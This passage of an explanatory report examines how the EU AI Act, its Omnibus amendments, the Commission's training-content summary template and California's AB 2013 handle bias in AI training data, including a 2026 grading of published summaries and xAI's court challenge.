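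Article 10 is also harder to apply to a hiring tool built on someone else's language model, because the vendor may never have seen the model's training text. The amended Act requires the vendor and its supplier to agree in writing on the information and technical access the vendor needs to comply. This could give vendors some leverage over suppliers that otherwise say little about their data. For hiring tools, the requirement takes effect in December 2027, along with the other high-risk duties.

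### Sensitive data for finding bias

To check its data for ethnic bias, a company usually needs to know people's ethnicity, and EU privacy law tightly restricts the use of such information. Article 4a, which the Omnibus added, lets providers of high-risk systems use it to detect and correct bias when other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. The original Act contained a similar permission. The Omnibus extended it to companies that use high-risk systems and to developers of other AI systems and models, but did not require these companies and developers to check for bias.

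This permission is already in force, so employers can start checking before their duties begin. Dataset creators often lacked demographic information for good legal reasons, and the permission removes part of that obstacle, which the datasheet's inventors could not do. It does not help if nobody recorded people's ethnicity.

Under the safeguards, the company must delete the sensitive data once it has corrected the bias, and must not give other parties access to them. These rules protect people from further misuse of their details, but they may also make it hard for an independent auditor to repeat the company's check.

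### Documents for regulators, and the missing standards

Providers of high-risk systems must also write technical documentation to show that they comply. According to the German engineering association VDE, the documentation covers the origin, scope and characteristics of the datasets and the procedures for labelling and cleaning them. Annex IV of the Act, which lists what it must contain, uses the word "datasheets".

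The documentation is intended for national authorities and notified bodies, which are organisations that certify products, and not for the woman whom the hiring model rejected. But officials, unlike ordinary readers of a datasheet, can send back a vague answer and demand a better one. Confidentiality also removes much of a company's reason to leave out embarrassing facts, although the company may still hesitate to give a regulator evidence against itself.

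Technical standards are supposed to turn Article 10's general phrases into specific procedures. If a company follows a European standard that the EU has formally adopted for the Act, officials presume that it complies with the duties the standard covers. A joint committee of two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, is responsible for these standards. Davenport, the head of one of the committee's working groups, discussed Article 10 in June 2025 in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act* (2025). More than a year later, the Omnibus still described the standards as delayed.

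VDE points companies to the international standards ISO/IEC 5259 on data quality and ISO/IEC 8183 on the data life cycle. They can guide a company but do not give it the same legal presumption.

A standard's definition of bias will matter a great deal. A 2021 ISO document cited by Ceccon and colleagues defines data biases as properties of data that, if unaddressed, make AI systems perform better or worse for different groups. A tester could use this definition to find a face classifier's errors on dark-skinned women. But the same test would miss prejudiced labels if the test records were labeled with the same prejudice. *Recital 67*, an explanatory passage of the Act reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, states that datasets, including their labels, should be representative and as free of errors as possible. A useful standard would specify how to check labels, for example by having independent people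 relabel a sample.

### The public summary of training content

Different rules apply to general-purpose models, and these are the ones now in force. Every provider, including those that release their models openly, must publish a summary of its training content using the template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The summary covers all stages of training, including fine-tuning. A provider that doesn't comply risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

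The Commission wants the summary to help copyright holders enforce their rights, and much of the form serves that purpose. It also hopes that developers who build on a model will use the summary to assess the diversity of its data and avoid discrimination. Yet the form has no question about bias:

| Subject | Datasheet | EU summary |
|---|---|---|
| People in the data | Whether the sample is representative; the size of each subgroup | Languages; regional or demographic details where "readily available", relevant and practicable |
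| Sources | How the makers chose and collected the material | Names of large public datasets and major websites; a general description of most other sources |
| Labels | What the labels record; who took part in collecting the data | A description of data that people labelled for the company |
| Cleaning | All changes to the raw data | Removal of illegal content; respect for copyright holders' opt-outs |
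| Offensive content | A direct question | No question, unless the content is illegal |
| Unfair treatment of groups | A direct question | No question |

Requiring demographic details only when they are "readily available" favours companies that have never measured them. A developer that has measured how much of its text is in African American English has a figure to report, but one that hasn't can leave the box empty. For web pages they scraped themselves, companies must describe "geographical, linguistic or demographic characteristics", but a company could read "or" as letting it choose which of these to describe.

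The entry on cleaning would miss an important source of skew. The Commission requires companies to describe how they removed illegal material, but it doesn't require them to describe the choices they make to improve a model's abilities. C4's word filter, which removed a lot of African American English, mostly targeted words that aren't illegal, so a company using a similar filter might not have to mention it.

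The summary is most useful for finding prejudice when it names a public dataset, because outsiders can then examine that dataset or look up existing audits. A reader who learned that a model had been trained on LAION's captions would know to look for hateful ones. But companies must name a public dataset only if it makes up more than 3% of the public data of the same type that they used. If a company used 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of public text, it would not have to name any dataset with fewer than 300 billion.

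Companies also list the websites they scraped, but only the top 10% by amount of content. Small firms can list only the top 5% or 1,000 sites, whichever is fewer. Readers could see from this list that a model was trained on Reddit, and infer that young men's interests were over-represented. They would be less likely to see whether the company had included little-known blogs. Companies do not have to give the exact mix of sources, and the middle range they can tick for the amount of text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens.

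Providers of general-purpose models must also keep confidential technical documentation, which regulators can read but outside researchers cannot. This is the only document in which the EU AI Act requires providers to describe any methods they used to detect biases in their data (Annex XI). Most openly released models are exempt.

### Microsoft's summary for Phi-4

*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reports that a search in January 2026 found no published summaries from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI. The Commission could not yet fine anyone, so this is better evidence of how companies behaved without a penalty than of how well the law works with one.

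The researchers did find four summaries from other organisations, along with a "data summary card" for Microsoft's Phi-4 that closely resembled the official form. They graded all five using a list of 242 checks:

| Model | Maker | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | B+ | A |
| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | B+ | B+ |
| Bielik v3 | SpeakLeash, an open Polish project | B+ | C+ |
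| Phi-4 | Microsoft | D | F |

Microsoft's document reveals very little about whose writing or pictures Phi-4 learned from. It scored zero for transparency and usefulness in the section on scraped data, where a provider should describe the geographical, linguistic or demographic make-up of its web pages. It scored 3.7% for transparency on public datasets. When asked whether it had trained the model on public data, Microsoft answered that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". The section on user data was missing. Microsoft did better on the general section, which includes languages, but a developer choosing a model for a hiring tool would need to know much more than that.

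Microsoft may not have meant the card to meet the legal duty, since Blankvoort and colleagues found nothing that identified it as the official summary. The summary for Phi-4 is also not due until August 2027, because Microsoft released the model in December 2024. The card is therefore less useful as evidence that Microsoft broke the law than as evidence of what a large company discloses when it can choose its own answers.

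A willing maker can use the same form to say more, as SpeakLeash did. In an optional box, it reported that Bielik's data included Polish and EU legal and administrative material, and Wikipedia pages in Silesian and Kashubian, two regional languages of Poland. Readers can tell from this that the makers considered speakers whom larger companies may overlook, but they can't tell from the names of the languages how the texts portray anyone.

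The grades measure the quality of the documents, not of the data. Bria AI got an A for usefulness partly because it trained only on licensed material, about which providers have to disclose little. None of the six qualities that the researchers assessed, such as clarity and completeness, concerns bias, so a company could get top grades for a clear and complete account of where it got prejudiced text.

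### California's law and xAI's challenge

California's AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI that is publicly available to Californians to post documentation about their training data online (Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic, 2026, *Trade Secrets 2026*). According to *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* by CAIDP, an advocacy group that supports the law, the documentation must include the datasets' sources or owners, their purpose and size, when developers collected and first used them, and how developers processed them. Developers must also disclose the data's copyright status, whether it contains personal information, and whether they used synthetic data.

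CAIDP names bias first among the risks that depend on the choice of training data, but nothing on its list of what the law requires is specifically about bias, the groups in the data or the people who labelled the data. The law therefore doesn't directly address sampling skew or historical prejudice. Like the EU summary, it can still give auditors a place to start. According to CAIDP, OpenAI and Anthropic have posted disclosures.

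xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, sued on 29 December 2025 to stop the law. In its complaint, which Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes, it called AB 2013 a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" and said that datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public". xAI also argued that the law unconstitutionally compels speech and is too vague.

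A federal judge refused to suspend California's law on 4 March 2026, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026). He found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. He did not hold that the law is constitutional, as the law firm Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* emphasises. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, and in July CAIDP expected a decision later in the year.

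California told the appeals court that its data disclosure law covers only commercial speech, because developers disclose facts that help consumers choose between AI products (quoted in MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court*, 2026). The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), a brief supporting greater transparency, argues that such laws also help people make decisions as citizens.

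The consumer argument does little for someone a hiring model rejects, since the employer chose the product. The argument may also explain why a state would avoid the most useful question in a datasheet, which is whether the data might lead someone to treat women unfairly. American courts generally give states more freedom to compel plain facts, such as when a company collected its data, than opinions, and the answer to that question is partly a matter of judgement. California could probably defend a duty to report the result of a specified test more easily than a duty to predict unfairness.

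### Trade secrets, small makers and empty forms

The trade-secret objection is strongest against disclosing lists of sources, which a rival could copy. A company reveals much less by reporting how many women are in its dataset, or how often a second group of annotators disagreed with its labels. Yet both public disclosure regimes concentrate on sources, largely because of copyright, and leave out most of the information about bias. A law written mainly to reduce bias could require less of the information companies most want to keep secret. Instructions to annotators would be a harder case, because they can reveal prejudice but clients often treat them as secret.

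Cost is a serious objection for a two-person company, but the evidence does not suggest that only large companies can comply. The summaries with the best grades came from organisations much smaller than Microsoft. Those organisations volunteered early and may have been unusually keen, so others could find the work harder. The EU has also reduced the burden by letting small and medium-sized companies, and those somewhat larger, use a simplified form for their technical documentation of high-risk systems. Notified bodies must accept this form.

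The hardest objection to answer is that documentation may change nothing. Microsoft's card shows that a company can fill in a field without answering the question, and fines would deter this only if officials read the answers. Even a perfect public summary could leave biased data unchanged. Article 10 is easier to defend because it requires providers to examine their data and act on what they find, and the documentation is meant to prove that they did. Whether they will look closely enough to find labels that reflect prejudice depends on standards and officials that were not ready by the original deadline.

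The delay gives researchers a chance to test the law. They could send matched applications to European hiring tools before December 2027 and again a year later, and compare newly designed tools with the older ones that remain exempt. Vendors decide when to redesign their products, so the two groups would differ in other ways too. The researchers would also need to vary dialect and work history, since developers may already have trained their models to pass tests that vary only names.
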